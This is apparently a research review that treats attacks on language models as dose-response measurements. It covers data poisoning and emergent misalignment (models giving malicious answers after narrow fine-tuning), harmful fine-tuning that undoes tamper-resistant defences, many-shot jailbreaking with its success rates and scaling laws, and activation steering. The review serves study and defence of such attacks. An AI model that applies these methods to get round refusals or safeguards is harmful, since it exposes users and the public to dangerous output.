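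Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, varied the dose and compared many more models. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. In one experiment, 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 percent of the examples (0 to 100 examples) showed compliance with a harmful request, and the rest were passages from books. Each model was trained on its set five times in batches of four, for 6,250 updates, which included 500 presentations of harmful examples at the highest dose. GPT-4o mini then scored answers to 50 harmful requests from 0 to 1, depending on how specific, convincing and free of refusal they were. From each model's score, the researchers subtracted the score it had received before fine-tuning.

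Larger models learned more harmful behavior from the same data. After five passes, the score rose by 0.063 (standard error 0.020) for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. If this is the natural logarithm, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.15 higher. The effect of size appeared after one pass, grew with the second and then changed little. Bowen and colleagues found the same trend when the training data taught political bias, but the evidence was weaker for a backdoor that made models write insecure code.

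The Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less from the fine-tuning. The researchers had singled out this series because it looked unusual. After correcting for that choice, they still put the probability of a truly reversed trend at 96 percent for harmful requests and above 99.9 percent for political bias. They also note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the trend may be due to that model's weakness rather than unusual robustness in the larger ones.

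These results compare the average response across four doses, so they don't show whether larger models need fewer examples (higher potency) or reach a higher ceiling (greater efficacy). A higher ceiling is plausible because specific, convincing answers score higher, and larger models tend to write better answers once they stop refusing.

### Narrow training data, broad misbehavior

Those experiments tested models on harmful requests similar to the ones in their training, but fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They named this effect emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) builds on this finding.

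Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect from wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. Malicious characters are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the model imitate them more, including their other behavior. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with downloadable parameters and traced them to web texts about villains and domination.

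Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad examples. They then asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Models trained on subtly wrong health advice showed misalignment when 25 percent of the examples were bad. Models trained on insecure code showed it at 75 percent, and only mildly. At 5 percent, the models showed no misalignment, although an internal feature linked to toxic characters was already more active.

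The harmful share at which misalignment appears also depends on how one tests the model. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice with harmful shares from zero to 100 percent. With reasoning switched on, a model trained on 75 percent harmful advice answered no differently from one trained only on correct advice, and a shift appeared only at 90 percent. With reasoning switched off, the same trained models shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason first, also shifted steadily. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text hid roughly half as much of the shift as real reasoning did, though Kaplan considers this estimate less certain. A tester who left reasoning on would have reported a threshold between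 75 and 90 percent, even though smaller harmful shares had already shifted the model.

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the number and share of bad examples rose together, with 25 percent corresponding to 1,500 of 6,000 examples. Evidence on which one matters is scattered. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, held the number of harmful medical examples at 1,247 and found nearly the same misalignment with and without correct examples. But the dataset had only 423 correct examples, and these models misbehaved almost exclusively after a trigger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found that adding unrelated chat data made little difference, while the subject of the bad advice mattered far more.

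Good advice on the same subject may protect a model better than unrelated chat data does. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on wrong career advice alone. Training on 5,900 examples made about 45 percent of its answers to test questions misaligned, and training on a random 5 percent of those examples (295) produced a slightly higher rate. In the OpenAI experiment, 300 examples of bad health advice mixed with 5,700 good ones had no visible effect. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models, subjects and judges differed, and misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Still, it resembles the backdoor results, in which clean data removed backdoors much faster when it contradicted the planted behavior. Correct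 health advice directly contradicts wrong health advice, unlike unrelated chat data.

Good examples can also reverse the effect after training. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 updates on four examples each, almost no misalignment remained. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that such rapid recoveries largely disappeared after controlling for differences in response length. Part of the apparent effect of good examples may therefore come from superficial features of the data.

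### Why one example is not a fixed unit

Paulo and colleagues also investigated whether all bad examples contribute equally. They estimated each example's influence, or how much the model's misbehavior would change if that example had slightly more weight in training. For an example m, the standard estimate is

influence = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, m)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, φ for the measure of misbehavior and ℓ for the training error on the example. Each gradient (∇) is the direction of parameter change that increases the quantity after it fastest, and H adjusts for the curvature of the overall training error. An example has high influence if learning it moves the parameters in a direction that increases misbehavior.

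The researchers checked these estimates by retraining the model on selected examples, with 12 runs for each selection. Removing a random fifth of the career advice left the misalignment rate at about 45 percent. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55. The choice of examples mattered much more when the model was trained on only 5 percent of the bad advice. The rate was then as low as 20 percent or as high as 60, depending on which examples they chose.

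Repetition also mattered. A single pass over 1 percent of the examples, or 59, had little effect, but that is only about four updates. When the researchers repeated 59 examples until the number of updates matched a full run, the 59 most influential examples produced most of the usual misalignment, while the 59 least influential barely raised it.

Which examples are influential depends on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Scores from other models were also generally less useful than OLMo's own for deciding which examples to remove from its training data. Paulo and colleagues looked for visible properties that would explain the differences. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have more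 influence, but the relationship was moderate.

The wording of the harmful examples can also have a large effect. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (Bowen, Murphy et al., 2024) reports that adding certain text to the examples, with the data otherwise identical, changed refusal rates by 40 percentage points or more.

Harmful training examples differ in strength, so counting them measures a dose less precisely than milligrams measure a dose of a pure drug. Assigning each example a fixed strength would not solve the problem, because the strengths would change from model to model. The doses in two studies that both report "100 harmful examples" are comparable only if the studies used the same examples and training settings, and even then the dose may be stronger for one model than for another.

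How well a model has learned the narrow task might predict broad misbehavior better than the number of training examples does. When Paulo and colleagues trained only on the least influential fifth of the data, the model's rate of bad advice within the training subject also fell, from about 95 percent to just under 80. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training error. This suggests that the schedule affects broad misbehavior mainly through how much the model learns.

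### How much fine-tuning can a defended model withstand?

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune it. Some researchers therefore try to build models that need a very large dose of fine-tuning before harmful behavior returns. They usually measure this tamper resistance in updates. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest number of updates needed to reduce the error on the attacker's data to a chosen level. Like a median lethal dose, this is the dose that produces a fixed response. Each measurement applies to one attack, with a particular dataset, learning rate and update method. A model's overall resistance is the minimum over all the attacks available to attackers, so the figure from any one attack may be too high.

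According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing defenses within several hundred fine-tuning updates or fewer. Most of those defenses try to suppress knowledge the model already has. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered texts on hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, removing 8 to 9 percent of documents, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. They tested the models with questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00002.

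The test ended at 10,000 updates, so we can't tell from it what dose would make the defense fail. O'Brien and colleagues say 10,000 is not a very large amount. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 updates can almost certainly run more. The researchers expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time, since the dataset and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

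O'Brien and colleagues' result is about knowledge, and refusal seems to be different. They also tested 1.7-billion-parameter models whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data. The attack trained the models on 3,900 examples, five times each, to make them comply with harmful requests, and filtering made them only slightly more resistant. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small subset of documents, but not for a general tendency such as compliance, which doesn't require any particular knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* therefore gives no reason to think that safety training itself could withstand 10,000 updates.

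Resistance to one attack often fails to carry over to another. The developers of a defense called TAR tested it with up to 500 updates. Two other groups later found that it held up poorly against their own fine-tuning attacks, and one of them used no more than 16 updates in any attack that O'Brien and colleagues list. Changing the fine-tuning data can be enough to defeat a defense. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this problem by testing defenses against many types of attack.

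The learning rate raises a further difficulty because its effect depends on how the model's parameters are written. Suppose a model's output is the product of two parameters, u × v. The pairs (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both give an output of 1, so the two models can't be told apart by their outputs. A small training update changes the output in proportion to u² + v², which is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second. The second model therefore learns about eight times as fast at first, from the same data and at the same learning rate.

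Rosati and colleagues rescaled the models from *Deep Ignorance* in a similar way, which left the models' answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned each version three times, for 293 updates each time. The table gives the median number of updates until a model first answered 60 percent of the training questions correctly, and its average accuracy at the end.

| Model | Updates to reach 60 percent | Final accuracy on training questions | Final accuracy on new questions |
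|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, original | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the original unfiltered one. It also made the unfiltered model learn them more slowly than the original filtered one, without removing any knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance is an artifact of how the parameters are written. This goes slightly beyond their results, because on new questions the rescaled filtered model still finished six points behind the original unfiltered one. With only three runs each, that gap could be due to chance. Their runs were also much shorter than the 10,000 updates in *Deep Ignorance*. But rescaling acts like a change in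 the learning rate for particular parameters, so their experiment gives good reason to doubt that resistance measured at one learning rate will hold at another. Reporting tokens instead of updates would not solve this problem, because the rescaled models learned faster or slower from the same amount of data.

Fine-tuning can also break a model, which makes its harm score harder to interpret. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports the mean number of updates over three runs and the final harm score, and marks the cases where the model had collapsed. Without those marks, readers could mistake a collapsed model for a successful attack, because the classifier sometimes flags repetitive or garbled text as harmful. The paper also notes that harmful fine-tuning can defeat all the newer defenses it considered.

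Other researchers fix the dose and report how much of the original behavior survives. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measures the probability that a model's answer opens with a refusal. In five models, this probability was between 0.52 and 0.92 before harmful fine-tuning and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterward. With a defense that works during fine-tuning, it stayed between 0.34 and 0.77. Such a defense can help a company that runs a fine-tuning service, but an attacker with a copy of the model's parameters can fine-tune without it.

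## How many examples in a prompt does it take to override refusals?

An attacker who can't fine-tune a model can still put examples in its prompt. Language models can pick up patterns from a prompt without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations, the model will tend to translate the next word. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability to override refusals. The prompt contains an invented conversation made up of examples, called shots, and the number of shots is the dose.

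Prompts could include large numbers of examples only once models could handle long inputs. According to Anthropic's research summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) was about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023. By April 2024, some models had context windows of a million tokens or more.

### From 5 shots to 256

The founding study, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024), tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and examined Claude 2.0 most closely. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests Claude 2.0 answered in four categories.

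| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Anil and colleagues report no effect at 5 shots and a consistent effect at 256. At 205 shots, though, the model still refused between about a quarter and three fifths of the requests, depending on the category. The success rate was still rising in the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens, so the maximum effect is unknown and the EC50, the dose that produces half of it, can't be calculated. In the table, half of the requests succeed at about 128 shots for deception and at more than 205 for violence.

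Other behaviors took fewer shots to elicit. About 8 shots, a sixteenth of the number needed for deception, were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user in half of its replies, although passing 90 percent took 256. On yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic traits, all five models gave the unwanted answer almost every time after about 128 shots.

### A power law for shots

Success rates reveal little at low doses, where nearly every attempt fails. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability a model assigned to a particular harmful answer, whether or not it would ever have written that answer. They took the negative logarithm of this probability and averaged it over many requests. If L is this average, a value near 0 means that the harmful answer is almost certain, and each increase of 1 makes it about 2.7 times less likely. As the number of shots n grew, L fell along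 a power law:

L = −E[log P] = C × n^(−α) + K

The exponent α sets how quickly L falls, and K is the level it approaches in very long prompts. If K is 0, C is simply the value of L at one shot. The number of shots needed to bring L down to a target value is then

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

Doubling C multiplies the number of shots needed by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 16 when α is 0.25. Suppose the target is L = 0.5, a probability of about 61 percent. If α is 0.5, an attacker needs (4/0.5)² = 64 shots when C is 4 and 256 when C is 8. If α is 0.25, the attacker needs 4,096 and 65,536 shots, respectively.

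When K is above 0, L − K replaces L in the formula, and K limits efficacy because no number of shots can reach a target at or below it.

The formula predicts the probability of one particular answer, not the attack's success rate. Every word of a long answer has to match, so L can exceed 100 even when the model often gives other harmful answers. To predict how many shots an attack needs, a researcher first has to find out which value of L corresponds to a successful attack.

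### Intercept and exponent

On a graph with logarithmic axes and K = 0, the power law is a straight line:

log L = log C − α log n

Anil and colleagues track the intercept, log C, separately from the exponent, α, because the two correspond to different kinds of protection. A higher intercept multiplies the number of examples needed by a fixed factor, which an attacker can overcome if there is room for a longer prompt. If the exponent were zero, adding examples would have no effect. In pharmacological terms, relative potency stays constant when only C changes, but when α changes, the ratio of doses depends on the target effect.

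Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but left the exponent largely unchanged. This held for both fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favors the ones that score well. The researchers then trained models specifically to resist the attack, using prompts with up to 10 shots, and tested them with up to 30. The intercept rose again, and the exponent hardly changed. Anthropic wrote in its summary that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

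If α is small, even a modest rise in the intercept may push the required number of shots beyond what fits in the context window, and Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough protection for some products. But they worry that a second attack can lower the intercept again. When they combined the shots with a known trick that sets a model's helpfulness against its safety training, the success rate rose at every prompt length. In a separate test on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, 128 shots alone succeeded against Claude 2.0 in 31 percent of cases, and combinations with other attacks reached about 40 percent. The best competing attack on that benchmark had succeeded in 2 percent. Adding an optimized string of characters made harmful answers far more likely in prompts without shots but had much less effect in long prompts.

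Changing the format also moved the intercept but left the slope about the same. Swapping the labels that mark the user's and the assistant's turns, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" seemed to make the attack slightly more effective. A filter that forces attackers to abandon the usual labels may therefore not make them use more shots.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had higher exponents and needed fewer shots, perhaps because they are generally better at learning from a prompt. The evidence that size affects the exponent is mixed, however. For an older family of models, a formula in which size changes only the final level fitted well on two ordinary question sets. The same formula did not fit the psychopathy questions.

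### Rival formulas

The power law can't describe a prompt with no examples, because L becomes infinite at n = 0. Anil and colleagues offer a "bounded" version that replaces n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted constant. This version fits better when the prompt has few examples.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a different curve from the assumption that a model treats its prompt as evidence about which task it is facing. In the simplest case there are two tasks, one in which the assistant complies and one in which it refuses. Before any shots, they have probabilities ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. A harmful answer has probability P⁺ if the task is to comply and P⁻ if it is to refuse. After n shots, its overall probability is

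P(n) = [ρ⁺ (P⁺)^(kn+1) + ρ⁻ (P⁻)^(kn+1)] / [ρ⁺ (P⁺)^(kn) + ρ⁻ (P⁻)^(kn)]

where k measures how much a model learns from each shot. This is a weighted average of P⁺ and P⁻, and the shots change the weights. The log-odds that the task is to comply are

log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + k × n × log(P⁺/P⁻)

Each shot therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds, and a related model includes steering strength in the same sum.

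The two laws imply different things about safety training. Suppose every 10 shots double the odds of compliance. If training has set the initial odds at 1 to 1,000, it takes about 100 shots to make them even, because doubling ten times multiplies them by 1,024. If training lowers the initial odds another thousandfold, to 1 to 1,000,000, the attacker needs only about 100 more shots. Under the power law, a higher intercept multiplies the required number of shots instead of adding to it.

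Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The formulas were the Bayesian law, the two power laws, and a logistic curve identical to the four-parameter logistic of toxicology, with the number of shots as the dose. Their average errors were all between 16 and 17 percent of the mean probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Finney's view that the choice of curve seldom matters seems to hold here too, at least within the range of the data.

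The choice of formula matters more for extrapolation, as when a developer has tested a few shots and wants to predict the effect of hundreds. The researchers tested this on small models trained on artificial data by fitting each formula to the first 5 percent of a curve and predicting the rest. The error was 4.9 percent for the Bayesian law, 6.2 percent for the power law, 8.1 percent for the logistic curve and 11.4 percent for the bounded power law. Whether the ranking would be the same for large commercial models is unknown.

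Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. In the Bayesian fit, this training lowered the initial probability of harmful behavior, but with enough shots that probability still rose to nearly 1. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding about the intercept, although the formula and the models were different. Arora and colleagues don't conclude that language models really are Bayesian, because the other formulas fit equally well.

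### Can training flatten the curve?

A later study, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), did change the exponent. Ackerman and Panickssery first reproduced the power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 48 shots. They then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a proper reply. After that, additional shots no longer made the harmful answer more likely on three of four test sets, and on the fourth they did so more slowly. With the most shots, the fine-tuned model gave almost no inappropriate answers, and it also refused fewer harmless requests than before. Removing the standard user and assistant labels from the prompt also flattened the slope on most test sets, whereas the format changes in the earlier study did not.

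Differences in the number of shots may explain part of the disagreement. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, so they measured whether resistance extended beyond the training range. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful questions or 65 insults, and never tested more shots than the model had seen in training. A curve that is flat up to 48 shots could start to fall again at higher shot counts.

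For the test set where a slope remained, they project that harmful answers would begin at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which they put at about four times the model's context window. However, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, so an attack of the projected length should be feasible.

### One refusal against hundreds of shots

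Some defenses add text to the prompt and leave the model unchanged. When Anil and colleagues put 20 examples of refusals before a 205-shot attack, the success rate fell only from 61 to 54 percent. A short warning before the attack, with a reminder after it, cut the rate to 2 percent. They had not yet measured how much such warnings interfere with legitimate use.

Position appears to account for much of the difference. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added one example of a refusal to 32-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without it, 63.5 percent of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 58.0 percent with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5 percent with it in the middle, and 4.2 percent with it at the end, after the harmful request. A refusal at the end worked about as well against 256 shots as against 32, and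 the model refused hardly any more harmless requests than before.

One refusal can outweigh 256 harmful answers, so examples do not all count equally. Because an example's effect depends on its position and content, the number of shots is an incomplete measure of the dose, much like the number of examples in fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues argue that examples in a prompt act like temporary fine-tuning. They tracked a model's internal activations for one harmful request as they added examples. With one example, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests. They moved closer to those for harmless requests with each doubling of the number of examples, and resembled them by 16. The researchers also show that, to a first approximation, the examples shift the activations in the direction that training on them would. But their formula averages the effects of the examples, so it doesn't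 by itself explain why more examples produce a larger shift.

### Number, length or content?

A prompt with more examples is also longer, and length alone might weaken a model's safety training. To separate the two effects, Kim and colleagues filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with examples of different sizes, so the longest prompts held 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests. The attack's success rate depended mainly on prompt length, and the number of examples only shifted the point where that rate began to drop.

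The content of the examples mattered little in the Llama models. Harmless questions and answers worked as well as harmful ones, or better, and so did meaningless filler text and a single example repeated hundreds of times. Anil and colleagues had found that content does matter. Examples about discrimination alone failed to elicit deceptive content from Claude 2.0, but a varied mixture of examples with no deception in it worked as well as the standard attack.

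One reason for the conflict may be that Kim and colleagues ran most of these tests with a hostile instruction at the top of the prompt, which is itself an attack. Attack success peaked at 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until near the maximum length. These experiments may therefore have measured how length changes the effect of a hostile instruction, more than how examples teach a model to comply. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B without assistant training, harmful examples did work better than harmless ones, as in-context learning would predict.

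A curve that rises, falls and rises again has no single EC50, and it doesn't fit any of the formulas above, whose curves only rise or only fall. Arora and colleagues would probably have missed the final rise, because they discarded the last tenth of each context window, where many models perform poorly.

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how prompt length affects refusals without any harmful examples or hostile instructions. They gave agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random text. As the text grew longer, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 percent, but the paper's abstract and main text are inconsistent about whether it fell to about 10 percent or only by half. GPT-5's rate remained high throughout.

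Grok 4 Fast refused less often in this test but did not become more dangerous, because its performance on both harmful and harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Very long prompts can impair a model's competence as well as its refusals, so a low refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model has become compliant or no longer functions.

Some developers screen prompts with classifiers, whose detection rate depends largely on the share of the text that is harmful. In *LongGuard* (2026), classifiers caught 76 percent of unsafe passages in inputs of about 250 tokens, but only 25 percent when harmless text extended the input to 32,000 tokens. When the unsafe passage was repeated to fill the longer input, the classifiers caught about 67 percent. A classic many-shot attack consists almost entirely of harmful examples, so it should be easier to detect than one harmful request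 after a long stretch of harmless text.

### Newer models

The large commercial models that Chen and colleagues tested were more resistant than the small open ones. About 10 percent of 32-shot attacks succeeded against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 256 shots, the success rate was 10.7 percent against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1 percent against DeepSeek-V3, and still rising slowly with the number of examples. This resistance was specific to the type of attack. A method that escalates gradually over a conversation succeeded against GPT-4o in 46 percent of cases on one set of requests and in all cases on another.

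For models that reason before answering, a curve showing the effect of the number of examples applies only at a stated amount of reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used many-shot attacks to try to make OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini give wrong answers to arithmetic and other mathematics problems. They varied both the length of the attacks and the computing time the models spent on reasoning. The attacks' success rate tended toward zero as reasoning increased, sometimes after an initial rise. Arithmetic has clear right answers, however, and they found that more reasoning helped less reliably where the rules about harmful content were ambiguous.

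Results for the 2026 models also depend heavily on the attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a single persuasive prompt, without feedback or search, succeeded in 0.42 percent of attempts against Fable 5, 3.00 percent against Opus 4.8 and 7.63 percent against Fable 5.1. These rates don't measure how quickly a model's resistance would weaken as examples are added to its prompt.

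## How strongly must a model's activations be steered?

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations directly, rather than indirectly through the prompt as worked examples do. As a language model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. Each layer in turn adds to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Steering adds one more vector to that total at a chosen layer.

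### From contrasting examples to a vector

To obtain the vector, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the trait and the other doesn't. For each question, they recorded the model's activations at one layer with each answer filled in, and then averaged the differences:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

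Here h⁺ is the activation with the answer that shows the trait, and h⁻ is the activation with the other answer. Steering adds αv to each activation, where α is the strength. A positive α pushes the model toward the trait, and a negative α pushes it away.

The vector also captures any other systematic difference between the two sets of texts. Tan and colleagues therefore randomized which answer carried the letter A, since the vector might otherwise encode the letter. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had the model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as cautious and helpful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflects how the instruction described the writer.

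### Why a strength of 10 can be huge or negligible

The effect of a given steering strength depends on how large the activations already are. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) measured the average norm, or size, of the residual stream at the steered layer in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It was 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, 10.4 in Mistral-7B, 267 in Qwen2.5-7B and 403 in Gemma-2-9B. The steering vectors all had a norm of 1, so a strength of 10 added a vector slightly larger than the average activation in Llama, but only about 2.5 percent as large as the average activation in Gemma.

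A gap in steering strengths between models may reflect only a difference in scale. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports strengths of 8 to 14 for a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 for a Gemma model. The paper warns that this gap doesn't mean one model's features are more effective than the other's, and attributes it mainly to how the two sets of feature vectors were stored. But its steering formula first divides each vector by its norm, so Gemma's larger activations seem a likelier explanation.

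A common remedy is to express strength as a fraction of the activation's norm. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines relative strength as

η = |α| × (norm of v) ÷ (average norm of h)

At η = 0.3, the added vector is 30 percent as large as a typical activation at that layer. Nadaf scaled the vector by the median norm over neutral prompts, while *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales it by the norm of each token's own activation. Using each token's own norm steers every token by the same proportion, whereas using an average or median steers tokens with small activations proportionally more.

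This correction removes much of the difference between models. When Bhandari and Wade steered models toward longer answers, the output stayed free of failures up to a strength of about 4 in Mistral, 8 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 200 in Gemma, a 50-fold range. Dividing these strengths by the norms above gives 0.38, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.50, a range of less than sixfold. Pinto applied the same correction to the EC50s of six cases in ordinary chat, which reduced the ratio of the largest to the smallest from 479 to 21.7. That was still above the factor of 10 that Pinto had set as the limit for calling the doses comparable. Without Gemma-3-12B, the remaining five cases were within a factor of 2.7 of each other.

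Steering at the same strength relative to the activation norm can also have different effects at different layers of one model. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the norm grew from about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model to about 188 at layer 24. Because the steering vector scaled with the norm, the same settings added a vector 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the model's output became incoherent. The paper suggests that steering is more damaging in layers close to the output.

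Steering strength can also be measured against the average difference between contrasting examples in the data. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), activations had norms of about 244 to 391, while the average difference between fearful and neutral examples had a norm of only 33 to 59. Adding a vector as large as a typical activation would therefore have pushed the model about seven times as far as that difference. "Strength 1" could mean the size of a typical activation or the size of a typical difference. Tan and colleagues' multipliers are in units of the typical difference.

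Some methods avoid the question of size by rotating the activation without changing its norm. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates it within a plane, and *Selective Steering* (2026) uses the same framework with angles from 0 to 360 degrees. These angles are awkward as doses because they specify where the activation should end up, so 0 degrees doesn't mean "no steering". A full turn also leads back to the start, so the curve can't level off. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the cosine similarity between the steered activation and the target direction, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. How far an activation has to move to reach a given similarity depends on where it started.

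*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* treats rotation angles and added strengths as not directly comparable. But one can be converted to the other in the simple case where the steering vector is at right angles to the activation. A relative strength of 0.3 then turns the activation by about 17 degrees, 0.5 by about 27 degrees and 1 by 45 degrees, and no strength can turn it by more than 90 degrees.

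None of these units accounts for how often the experimenter adds the vector. Bhandari and Wade added it only at the last token position, which means adding it hundreds of times during an answer of several hundred tokens but only once for a multiple-choice question scored in a single step. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of the second kind, stayed flat at every strength they tried, but fell from 80 to 36 percent when they steered all positions. A full description of a steering dose therefore includes the layer and the token positions as well as the strength.

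### Why the effect is S-shaped and the cost is quadratic

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the shape of the curve for a simplified language model. They divide the vocabulary into groups of words, each standing for a concept. Each text belongs to one concept, and words from that concept are more likely to come next. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly and converts activations into word scores in a single step. In this model, steering changes the probability p(z) of each next word z as follows:

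p(z) after steering ∝ p(z) × e^(α × M(z))

M(z) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the word is after texts that show the concept than after the contrasting texts. Each unit of strength multiplies a word's weight by a fixed factor, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the words for a concept start with a combined probability of 1 percent, and M is 2 higher for each of these words than for any other word. Each unit of strength then adds 2 to the concept's log-odds, so its probability rises to 7 percent at strength 1, 36 percent at 2, 80 percent at 3 and 97 percent at 4. This curve is logistic in the strength, whereas the logistic curve used in toxicology is logistic in the logarithm of the dose. When M varies among the words within a group, the curve is stretched unevenly, but the concept's probability still only rises.

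As steering gets stronger, the probability of a single word usually rises and then falls. A word moderately linked to the concept becomes more likely at first, then less likely as words with stronger links gain probability. Eventually a few words have almost all of the probability. At a strength of 200 toward "joy", the most likely next words in real models included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Text can therefore fully express the concept but no longer make sense.

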